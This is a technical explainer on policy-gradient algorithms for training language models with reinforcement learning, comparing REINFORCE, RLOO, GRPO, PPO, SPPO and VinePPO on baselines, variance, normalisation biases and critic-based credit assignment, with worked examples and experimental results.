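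Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE, which uses the full return, with a version that uses the return from each token on, and found no benefit from the token-level return. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers. On Reddit summaries, REINFORCE won 70.7 per cent of the time and the token-level version 70.4 per cent. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figures were 37.9 and 36.4 per cent with Pythia-6.9B, and 55.3 and 52.3 per cent with Llama-7B. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. However, the token-level version also used a trained baseline for each prefix, while REINFORCE used a simple average of past rewards. A poorly trained baseline could have hidden a gain from the shorter return.

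Implementations differ in how they apply the KL penalty. Lambert describes RLOO as including the whole penalty in the response's reward and PPO as applying it token by token. GRPO usually leaves the penalty out of the reward and adds it to the loss as a separate term for each token.

### Baselines without a critic

The expected reward V(x) is unknown, so algorithms without a critic need some other estimate of what the policy usually achieves. The cheapest is a moving average of past rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues write as

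$$b_{\text{MA}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} r(x^{s}, y^{s})$$

where S is the number of training steps so far and (x^s, y^s) the prompt and response at step s. The estimator stays unbiased if the average covers only earlier steps. (An average that included the current response would break the condition in the proof, though only slightly once S is large.) Its weakness is that it is the same for every prompt. If easy prompts earn about 2 and hard ones about −1, a baseline of 0.5 makes nearly every answer to an easy prompt look good and nearly every answer to a hard one look bad, whatever its quality relative to other answers to the same prompt.

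RLOO's average over the other k − 1 responses is specific to the prompt:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r(x, y_j)$$

Each response now has a different baseline, which the proof allows. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that the baseline may vary from sample to sample as long as it does not depend on the sample it is applied to. The baseline for y_i is computed from the other k − 1 responses, which are independent of y_i given the prompt, so RLOO is unbiased.

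With few samples, the average of the other responses' rewards is a noisy baseline. Zhou and colleagues find that the estimator's error for a prompt is the error it would have with the true V(x) as baseline, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/k². In the two-token example, the variance is (k + 1)/(k − 1) times what the true V(x) would give with the same number of responses, which is 3 times for k = 2, 1.67 times for k = 4, and 1.03 times for k = 64. DeepSeek used groups of 64 when it introduced GRPO, and Zhou and colleagues consider the remainder negligible at that size.

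If the total number of responses per update is fixed, however, larger groups mean fewer prompts, which adds noise to the estimate because prompts differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues therefore find an optimal group size between the extremes. Their main proofs cover only the leave-one-out form, and a supplement covers GRPO's further modifications.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with four samples won 77.9 per cent of comparisons on Reddit summaries, while the moving-average baseline won 70.7 per cent. Part of that gain may come from averaging four gradient estimates per prompt instead of using one.

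ReMax uses a different response to the same prompt as its yardstick. It generates the greedy response ŷ, which takes the most probable token at every step, scores it, and subtracts that score:

$$A^{\text{ReMax}} = r(x, y) - r(x, \hat y), \qquad \hat y_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{t-1})$$

The prompt and the current parameters determine ŷ before the policy samples y, so this estimator is also unbiased. The baseline requires one extra generation and one extra call to the reward model. Its benefit depends on how typical the greedy response is. In the two-token example, all choices are tied, so the greedy response could be any of the four. If it is aa, the baseline is 1 and the variance falls from 0.172 to 0.047. If it is bb, the baseline is 0 and the variance stays at 0.172.

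### GRPO and the standard deviation

GRPO compares each response with its whole group of G responses, itself included, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Including a response in its own baseline violates the condition in the proof, but the effect is mild. The response's own reward makes up 1/G of the baseline, so 1/G of the signal cancels. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) both derive that, before the division by the standard deviation, the average estimate is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. This factor preserves the gradient's direction and is the same for every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

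Multiplying the numerator of GRPO's advantage by G/(G − 1) gives the RLOO advantage exactly, as Lambert shows. Liu and colleagues started from the token-level MDP and arrived at Dr. GRPO, which uses this numerator without the division, while Ahmadian and colleagues started from the bandit and arrived at RLOO. The two formulations therefore led to estimators that differ by a constant factor.

The standard deviation does more harm to the estimator, because it depends on the rewards in the group, including the response's own, and varies from prompt to prompt. With a checker's rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four answers out of eight are correct, and dividing by it doubles the group's gradient. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the gradient triples. With one correct answer in a group of 64, dividing multiplies the gradient by eight. Prompts that the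 policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails thus get extra weight, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. (A group in which all answers earn the same reward has no signal with or without the division.)

If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the unnormalised estimator follows the gradient of p. In very large groups the standard deviation of the rewards approaches √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives the gradient of a different objective, 2 arcsin √p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this limit to relate the three algorithms in its title, and Zhou and colleagues credit the underlying result to Davis and Recht (2025). Under this objective, raising a success rate from 1 to 2 per cent counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

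That is a bias if the goal is to maximise the average reward. Lambert points out that removing the division reduces the weight of hard questions that only one or two responses got right, which may be the questions the model could learn most from. Developers might want to emphasise those questions, but they should then make the extra weight part of the objective, since it does not make the estimate of average reward more accurate.

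Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the choice between the two group baselines irrelevant. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning* proves that standardised RLOO advantages equal GRPO's, because the factor G/(G − 1) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

### Averaging the loss when lengths differ

The last step is to combine the token terms into one number that the software can differentiate. For response i of length T_i, each token contributes a loss of −A_i log π(y_t | s_t), and Lambert distinguishes three ways to average these losses:

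- per response: take the mean over the tokens of each response, then the mean over responses (standard GRPO, and some versions of PPO);
- per token: add up all token losses in the batch and divide by the total number of tokens (an algorithm called DAPO);
- by a constant: add up the token losses of each response and divide by a fixed number, such as the maximum length (Dr. GRPO).

If every response has the same length, as with the 24-token book continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, choosing between averaging per response and dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient. When lengths differ, averaging per response changes their relative weights. In one of Lambert's examples, a four-token response and a seven-token response have the same advantage. Averaging per response gives each token a gradient weight of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one, while a constant divisor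 gives 0.14 in both.

Averaging per response looks like the natural choice for the bandit formulation, in which each response is one action and should count once. But the average over responses already counts each one once. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its token terms, and dividing that sum by T_i turns it into something else. What the estimator follows on average, for a fixed baseline b, is

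$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - b}{T}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{T}\right] - b\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

The baseline b no longer drops out, because T depends on the sampled response. If b is positive, the second term pushes the policy toward longer responses, which have a smaller 1/T. Among responses with a positive reward, the first term pushes it toward shorter ones.

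For example, with a baseline of 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0, and responses of either 100 or 1,000 tokens, dividing by length gives a correct answer a weight of 0.005 if it is short and 0.0005 if it is long. The weights for wrong answers are −0.005 and −0.0005. Training therefore favours short correct answers over long correct ones, and long wrong answers over short wrong ones, although the reward doesn't depend on length. A policy that can't find the right answer can reduce its penalty by writing a longer response.

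Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in GRPO and found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every text has the same length. They also argue that the division may account for part of the steady growth in response length during DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, which many readers took as a sign of developing reasoning skill.

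To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, so some lengthening comes with learning to solve the problems. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on test questions than GRPO did, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The division by length is the likelier cause, given the formula above.

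*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests the normalisation choices separately, using a one-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9 and 54.4 per cent of problems in two runs, against 52.6 per cent for standard GRPO. The average gap between the methods is smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, and none of the normalisation choices mattered much. A length bias has little time to build up in such short training on easy problems, so the result is better evidence about early accuracy than about runaway length.

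Other developers have dropped the division too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven further methods without it. Averaging per token is a reasonable alternative. All responses in a batch then share one divisor, so their relative weights stay correct, and the divisor varies little between batches if the batches are large. The exact value of a constant divisor doesn't matter, since it only scales the gradient and the learning rate can compensate.

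## Value functions, and the case for one advantage per response

REINFORCE, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO all compare a response's reward with a baseline for the prompt, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. The token-level formulation allows a finer comparison, because every prefix also has an expected reward, which each new token can raise or lower. PPO trains a critic to estimate these expected rewards. The critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities, so it adds a lot of computation, and researchers disagree about whether the benefit justifies the extra computation.

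### The value of a prompt and the value of a prefix

The *value* of a state is the expected return when the policy continues from that state. With γ = 1, one reward at the end and no KL penalty, the value of a prefix is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \;\big|\; y \text{ begins with } y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \big]$$

The first prefix, s₁, is the prompt alone, so V(s₁) is the same as V(x), the policy's expected reward on the prompt. (With a KL penalty, V(s_t) also includes the expected penalties for the tokens still to come.)

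V(x) is the only value the bandit formulation needs. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which treats RLVR as a contextual bandit, describes it as the standard near-optimal baseline. RLOO estimates it by averaging the rewards of the other responses. The token-level formulation adds a value for every longer prefix. In the two-token example, where every response except bb earns 1, V(x) is 0.75, the value after a is 1 and the value after b is 0.5. The policy chooses each token half the time, so the values after a and b average to 0.75. At every prefix, the value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

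*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the reward model, which evaluates complete responses, from the critic, which estimates future value from partial ones. The correct value of a prefix also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example learned to always write a after b, the value of b would rise from 0.5 to 1, although no reward had changed. The critic therefore has to be updated as the policy changes during training.

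The two formulations also differ in how much must be estimated. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares them as completion-level and token-level views. In the completion-level view, the quality of an action is r(x, y), which the reward model supplies, so only V(x) is unknown. In the token-level view, the quality of a token is the expected reward after choosing it, Q(s_t, y_t), which is also unknown.

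The simplest way to train a critic is to run it on every prefix of a sampled response and move each prediction towards the reward that the full response received. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction for a prefix is the average reward of the responses that begin with it, which is V(s_t). But almost every long prefix occurs only once in training, so the critic has only one noisy reward for that prefix and must generalize from similar ones.

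### Exact advantages for single tokens

The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at the same prefix, A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t). Because adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix, Q(s_t, y_t) is just V(s_{t+1}), and

$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

for every token except the last, whose advantage is r(x, y) − V(s_T). The advantage of a token is thus the change in expected reward that it causes. Summing over the response cancels every intermediate value and leaves r(x, y) − V(x). The whole-response advantage is therefore the total of the exact token advantages.

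| Response | Reward | Whole-response advantage, given to both tokens | Exact advantage of first token | Exact advantage of second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| bb | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

In the response ba, the first token was a mistake, since it cut the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.5, and the second token repaired it. REINFORCE gives both tokens +0.25, which makes the mistake more probable. This error is corrected only on average, because sampling bb produces a larger update in the opposite direction. The exact advantages are −0.25 for the first token and +0.5 for the second.

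The true gradient for the first token's parameter is 0.125. REINFORCE with the baseline of 0.75 estimates it with a variance of 0.03125, as in the previous section. With exact advantages, the estimate is 0.125 whichever response the policy samples, so the variance is 0. The next table gives the variance for all three parameters. Its middle column shows an intermediate method, which subtracts the value of the prefix from the observed reward.

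| Parameter | Reward minus V(x) | Reward minus V(s_t) | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0 |
| Second token, after a | 0.0078 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token, after b | 0.0234 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.0469 | 0.0156 |

At the first token, subtracting V(s_t) is no better than subtracting a prompt-only baseline, because the prefix is just the prompt. It helps at the second token, where the critic can take into account how the response began.

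How much could this matter for longer responses? Given the prefix, the exact advantage of the next token averages zero, so the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, y_t)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

In the example, 0.0625 and 0.125 add up to 0.1875, the variance of a reward that is 1 three times out of four. With one advantage per response, the advantage used for each of the T tokens has the full variance of the reward, so the total is T times as large. If the tokens' gradients are similar in size and unrelated to the advantages, exact token advantages reduce the mean square of the gradient estimate by a factor of T.

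That is the best theoretical argument for the token-level view, but the factor is an upper limit that requires a perfect critic. The intermediate method, which subtracts V(s_t) from the observed reward, gains far less. Compared with subtracting V(x), it roughly halves the mean square if the outcome becomes clear at an even rate over the response, and gains almost nothing if the outcome stays unclear until the last few tokens.

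### Generalised advantage estimation

Critics make errors in practice, so an algorithm needs a way to set how much it relies on them. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced an estimator, GAE, that controls this with a single parameter, λ. PPO adopted GAE. Schulman and colleagues developed it for simulated robots learning to run and stand up, where an action can affect the reward many steps later.

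Write V̂ for the critic's estimate. The basic quantity is the *temporal-difference residual*

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where r_t is the reward on token t and V̂ is 0 once the response has ended. It compares the critic's prediction before the token with the token's reward plus the prediction after it. With γ = 1, a perfect critic and no reward on the token, δ_t is the exact advantage.

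One can also wait k tokens before consulting the critic again. This uses the rewards observed in between, followed by the critic's estimate of the rest:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big) + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j \delta_{t+j}$$

The second equality holds because each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. GAE averages these estimators with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. The residual δ_{t+l} appears in every estimator with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimators add up to λ^l. Hence

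$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

In standard RLHF, with γ = 1 and one reward at the end, the sum simplifies. For a token followed by n more tokens,

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \underbrace{\lambda^{n}\, r(x,y)}_{\text{observed reward}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k})}_{\text{critic's later estimates}} - \hat V(s_t)$$

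The weights on the observed reward and the critic's later estimates always add up to 1. At λ = 0 the reward reaches only the last token, and every earlier token depends on the critic. At λ = 1 all the later estimates disappear, and what remains is

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = r(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This is the intermediate method in the variance table. V̂(s_t) is now only a baseline that depends on the prefix, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged however wrong it is. This holds only if the critic has not already trained on the same response, since its estimate could then depend on the outcome. Schulman and colleagues conclude more generally that λ = 1 introduces no bias whatever the critic's accuracy, while λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

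In the two-token example with a perfect critic, the variance for the first token's parameter is 0.03125 λ², so λ = 0.5 cuts it to a quarter of its value at λ = 1 and leaves the mean at 0.125. If the critic instead swaps the values of the two prefixes, giving 0.5 after a and 1 after b, the average gradient becomes 0.25 λ − 0.125. At λ = 1 this is the correct 0.125. At λ = 0.5 it is zero, and the policy learns nothing about its first token. At λ = 0 it is −0.125, so training favours b, the worse choice. More samples would only make the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise. For this reason Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance. They still found values of λ below 1 useful on their robots, where the critics were accurate enough.

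The right λ also depends on response length. At λ = 0.95, the observed reward has a weight of about 0.31 in the first token's advantage estimate for a 24-token response, but only 0.006 for a 101-token one. In longer responses, the advantage estimates for early tokens come almost entirely from the critic.

### Ahmadian and colleagues' case against the critic

In 2024, PPO was the usual algorithm for RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO solved problems RLHF doesn't have, and that one advantage per response was enough. Their argument rests on three premises about RLHF.

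One premise is that the reward arrives only at the end. Before the end marker, the only non-zero rewards are the KL terms, which they call "not meaningful", so they see no reason to model partial responses. The premise is correct for standard RLHF, but prefixes can still differ in value. In the two-token example, the reward also arrives at the end, and prefix a has twice the value of prefix b. Delayed reward is the usual reason for having a value function, which estimates how good an action was without waiting for the reward.

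Because the transitions are deterministic, the token-level MDP can be reduced to a bandit with the same objective. This equivalence does not determine which gradient estimator has the lower variance. Deterministic transitions remove the environment's randomness, but the policy still samples every later token at random. In the example, that sampling was enough to make one estimator four times as noisy as another.

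Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the variance is already low in RLHF because training starts from a strong model. Earlier reports that REINFORCE failed on language had mostly involved models with random or weak starting parameters. They examined a supervised fine-tuned Llama-7B and found that, after the first token, it put about 60 per cent of the probability on its most likely next token and more than 90 per cent on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. The policy therefore chooses mostly from a small part of the vocabulary, but its responses still vary. A model that gave its most likely token a probability of 0.6 at every step would produce its most likely 20-token response about once in 27,000 attempts. Whether the variance is low depends on how much the rewards of the different responses vary, which token probabilities don't measure.

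Ahmadian and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. They concluded that accepting bias to reduce variance is not worthwhile in RLHF. That conclusion is fair for the critics they trained, but the result is weaker evidence that the variance was low to begin with, because an inaccurate critic would produce the same ordering even if the variance were high.

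Their main experiment, which produced the win rates in the previous section, also included PPO. The table adds its results on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's dialogues (HH). For each model and dataset, all methods used the same reward model in training, and GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 test prompts. The "vanilla policy gradient" is the token-level version of REINFORCE, equivalent to PPO without clipping and with λ = 1.

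| Method | Wins on TL;DR, Pythia (%) | Wins on HH, Pythia (%) | Wins on HH, Llama (%) | Mean response length on HH, Llama (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |

The comparison between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient comes closest to isolating the formulation, although their baselines differ. The gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on the difference between two win rates is about 2 points, so even the largest gap is weak evidence. Small gaps are also roughly what the variance calculation predicts, since at λ = 1 a perfect critic would at best roughly halve the mean square if the reward became predictable at a steady rate over the response. In this experiment, a learned prefix baseline at λ =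 1 brought no visible benefit on answers of a few dozen tokens.

PPO's deficit is much larger, 23.3 points behind REINFORCE on HH with Llama. Token-level modelling alone can't explain it, because vanilla policy gradient also works at the token level and beat PPO there by 20.3 points. PPO added bootstrapping, which includes the critic's own estimates in the targets, and clipping, which limits how far the policy moves. Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing clipping made little difference and, if anything, helped slightly, so bootstrapping is the most likely cause.

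Tuning may also have played a part. The PPO model's responses on HH averaged 16.5 tokens, far shorter than the other models' responses, which suggests that training had gone wrong beyond ordinary noise. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and the vanilla policy gradient and three for RLOO, and chose 10⁻⁶ for all of them.

The sweep over λ was also coarse. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note that several studies, including this one, compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values, at which the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens. They chose λ = 0.4^(1/8192), or about 0.999888, so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep about 40 per cent of the final reward. On procedurally generated reasoning puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model earned clearly more reward with this λ than with λ = 1. The result comes from two runs per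 setting and one group of tasks, but it suggests that a critic's estimates can be worth using in small amounts. By the same rule, λ would be about 0.98 for the 47-token answers that REINFORCE produced on HH, between two values that Ahmadian and colleagues tried.

### A critic that reads only the prompt

The question is more pressing for reasoning models, whose responses run to thousands of tokens. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues consider extra samples to take far fewer resources than training a critic, but Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a training step has to wait for the slowest response in each group.

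Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, published in April, keep a critic and make the bandit formulation explicit. In their method, sequence-level PPO, the critic reads the prompt and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. After the policy has generated one response, every token receives the same advantage,

$$A = R - \hat V(x)$$

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic learns with a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The rest is ordinary PPO, including the clipping applied to each token. SPPO therefore uses the bandit formulation for credit and keeps the tokens for everything else. Unlike GRPO, it needs only one response per prompt.

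Wang and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
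| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

SPPO had the highest score at both sizes and reached its best score about 5.9 times as fast as GRPO. A critic with 1.5 billion parameters was good enough for the 7-billion-parameter policy and gave a slightly higher average, 58.56. This makes sense if predicting whether a problem is solvable is easier than solving it.

SPPO's leads over GRPO are small. At 7 billion parameters, the lead comes entirely from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where SPPO scored 50.83 per cent and GRPO 47.08 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, that is a difference of 18 correct answers out of 480. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods tied or GRPO was slightly ahead. GRPO also gives one advantage to the whole response, so comparing it with SPPO tests two ways of estimating V(x) and does not test token-level credit.

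The prompt critic was only moderately accurate. On 200 held-out prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.642 with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts. The policy solved most prompts either almost always or almost never, but the critic predicted about 0.5 for the hardest and 0.8 for the easiest. A prompt that the policy never solves should give no signal. In GRPO it gives none, because all the rewards in the group are equal, but in SPPO each failure gets an advantage of about −0.5. The effect averages out over many responses, so it is noise rather than bias.

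### The "tail effect"

Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's weakness in their comparison to what they call the tail effect. They plotted the token-level critic's estimates along correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, and the two sets of curves overlapped until the last few tokens. On correct responses, the estimate then rose towards 1, so the advantage of the remaining tokens shrank to almost nothing. They conclude that credit depends on a token's position rather than its contribution. They also argue that GAE must propagate a late reward back across thousands of tokens, which introduces bias.

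The argument about bias doesn't fit their experiment. Their PPO baseline used γ = λ = 1, and they note that GAE then reduces to the observed return minus V̂(s_t), so every token receives the full reward directly. At this setting, a poor critic adds variance but no bias.

The plotted curves don't explain the gap either. While the estimates stay flat, V̂(s_t) is close to V̂(x), so PPO's advantage is close to R − V̂(x), which is SPPO's advantage. If the critic distinguishes good responses from bad ones only at the end, PPO should give nearly every token about the same advantage as SPPO does.

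An exact value function would produce a vanishing advantage at the end of a response. In the two-token example, the second token gets an advantage of 0 when the first is a, because the response is certain to succeed either way. Likewise, once a model has worked out the right answer, the tokens that write it down deserve little credit. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. The critic could be missing errors in the middle of the reasoning, or the outcome could remain uncertain until late in the response. Telling these apart would require the true prefix values, for instance from many continuations sampled at each point, and Wang and colleagues don't report any.

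They also claim that PPO's variance grows in proportion to response length, while SPPO's doesn't depend on length. However, with a single reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the return is at most 0.25 at any length. The variance of the gradient does grow with length, because the estimate sums more token terms, but this applies to SPPO as well.

The remaining problem is noise from a bad critic. If the critic's estimate for a prefix is wrong by e, the mean square of the advantage at that prefix rises by e². A typical error of 0.3 would add 0.09 to a quantity that is at most 0.25 for a perfectly calibrated prompt baseline. This increase matters, but it seems too small to explain why PPO left the smaller model worse than it was before training.

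Differences in settings are another possible cause. At 1.5 billion parameters, the published training scripts give PPO's critic a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twice the rate for SPPO's critic. Only the PPO runs warmed up the critic, for 50 steps, during which the policy normally stays fixed. If it stayed fixed here, PPO's policy had a quarter fewer updates than SPPO's at 7 billion parameters, where training lasted 200 steps.

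Wang and colleagues did rule out the change of loss as the reason SPPO works. When they trained PPO's token-level critic with SPPO's cross-entropy loss, the scores deteriorated just as they had with the standard loss, so they stopped both runs at 500 steps. To show that the formulation is the reason, they would also need to run SPPO with the PPO runs' learning rate and warm-up.

They also tested both algorithms on five classic control problems, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each episode. SPPO matched or beat PPO on all five, and PPO's success rate on one, a hopping robot, stayed near zero. These runs used batches of 8 to 64 episodes, which gives a critic little data to learn from. The results are evidence that estimating a value for every state can be not worth the difficulty when rewards are rare, and that this problem isn't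 specific to language.

Venkatraman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of an ordinary token-level critic and GRPO's group mean on a 4-billion-parameter model, with λ = 1 throughout and matched policy training settings. The critic did better on the procedural reasoning puzzles with groups of 8 and slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. It did clearly worse on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn over as many as 32,768 tokens. They didn't match total computation, so the critic had the advantage of extra hardware time.

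Since λ = 1 keeps all of these estimates unbiased, the mixed results depend on how well the critic predicted the outcome. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that Sudoku was hard for the critic because judging a half-filled grid means working out whether it still has a solution, which is most of the work of solving it. A group mean avoids this problem because it uses only the final rewards of the other attempts. They think this is why GRPO remains hard to beat with a poorly trained critic, even though it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response.

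## The case for giving different parts of a response different credit

In a long solution, a few steps usually decide the outcome. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the answer depends only on step 3, where the policy picks the right formula half the time. With a baseline of 0.5, whole-response credit gives all 20 steps +0.5 when the answer is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. This credit is appropriate for step 3, but for the other 19 steps it is noise that averages out only over many responses.

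Equal credit also gives some steps credit with the wrong sign, as with the first token of ba in the two-token example. Training makes an algebra slip more probable if it is later corrected and the solution reaches the right answer, and makes good reasoning less probable if the final number is miscopied. Other responses correct both errors on average, so equal credit adds noise, which a developer can reduce only by sampling more responses.

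Exact advantages would avoid both problems, but calculating them requires the value of a half-finished solution, which nobody knows in advance.

### VinePPO: measuring a step by restarting from it

Restarts make such values fairly easy to measure, because the share of continuations from a prefix that succeed is an estimate of the prefix's value. VinePPO, an algorithm from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces PPO's critic with such estimates and leaves the rest of PPO alone. It handles each sampled response as follows:

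1. Split the response into reasoning steps.
2. Restart the policy from the prefix before each step and sample K continuations.
3. Average the rewards of the K continuations to estimate the value of that prefix.
4. Subtract the estimate before a step from the estimate after it, and give the difference to every token in the step.

In symbols, with s_j the prefix before step j and y^(k) a response that the policy completed from s_j,

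$$\hat V(s_j) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y^{(k)}), \qquad \hat A_j = \hat V(s_{j+1}) - \hat V(s_j)$$

After the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimate. The estimates are unbiased because the same policy generates the continuations and the transitions are deterministic. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and trains the policy on the original response.

The next table shows an invented five-step solution with K = 9. Starting from the prompt, the policy solves the problem in 5 of 9 attempts, so whole-response credit would be 1 − 0.56 = +0.44 for every step.

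| Step | Successes before the step | Successes after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0 |
| Drops a minus sign | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | −0.44 |
| Simplifies | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 |
| Checks the result and repairs the sign | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | +0.78 |
| States the correct answer | 8 of 9 | reward 1 | +0.11 |

The advantages add up to 0.44, which is the reward minus the prompt's value, but each one is a rough estimate. When the true value is near one half, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. In a single response, only steps with large effects can therefore be distinguished from noise.

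VinePPO's developers tested it with two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). They first fine-tuned each model on the training set. Every reinforcement-learning method then learned from 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes over the data, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The developers searched widely for good PPO settings and used the same ones for VinePPO, so the two methods differ only in their value estimates. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the first attempt.

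| Method | MATH, 1.1B | GSM8K, 1.1B | MATH, 7B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 40.3 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| RLOO | 17.3 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 75.3 |
| GRPO | 17.8 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 74.8 |
| PPO | 18.1 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 78.9 |
| VinePPO | 23.0 | 53.4 | 46.0 | 80.1 |

VinePPO led in all four columns, by 1.2 to 4.9 points over PPO, and for a given model its lead was larger on the harder problems. PPO beat RLOO and GRPO clearly in three columns and narrowly in the fourth, the reverse of what Ahmadian and colleagues found for chat and summaries. However, PPO had the most thorough tuning. The developers started RLOO and GRPO from PPO's settings and adjusted them further to keep training stable. The budget of 64 responses also excludes the continuations VinePPO samples for its estimates.

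On MATH with the small model, VinePPO's accuracy rose with the number of continuations, from 19.9 per cent with K = 1 to 21.2 with K = 3 and 23.0 with K = 9. Even with K = 1 it beat PPO by 1.8 points, which is odd because its advantage estimates are so noisy. A single continuation returns 0 or 1, so the estimated advantage of a step can only be −1, 0 or 1. The mean square of this estimate is 2V(1 − V), where V is the true value before the step. That is exactly twice the mean square of R − V, the advantage that PPO with λ = 1 would use if its critic were perfect. Unless the gap is due to chance, PPO's critic must have been far from perfect.

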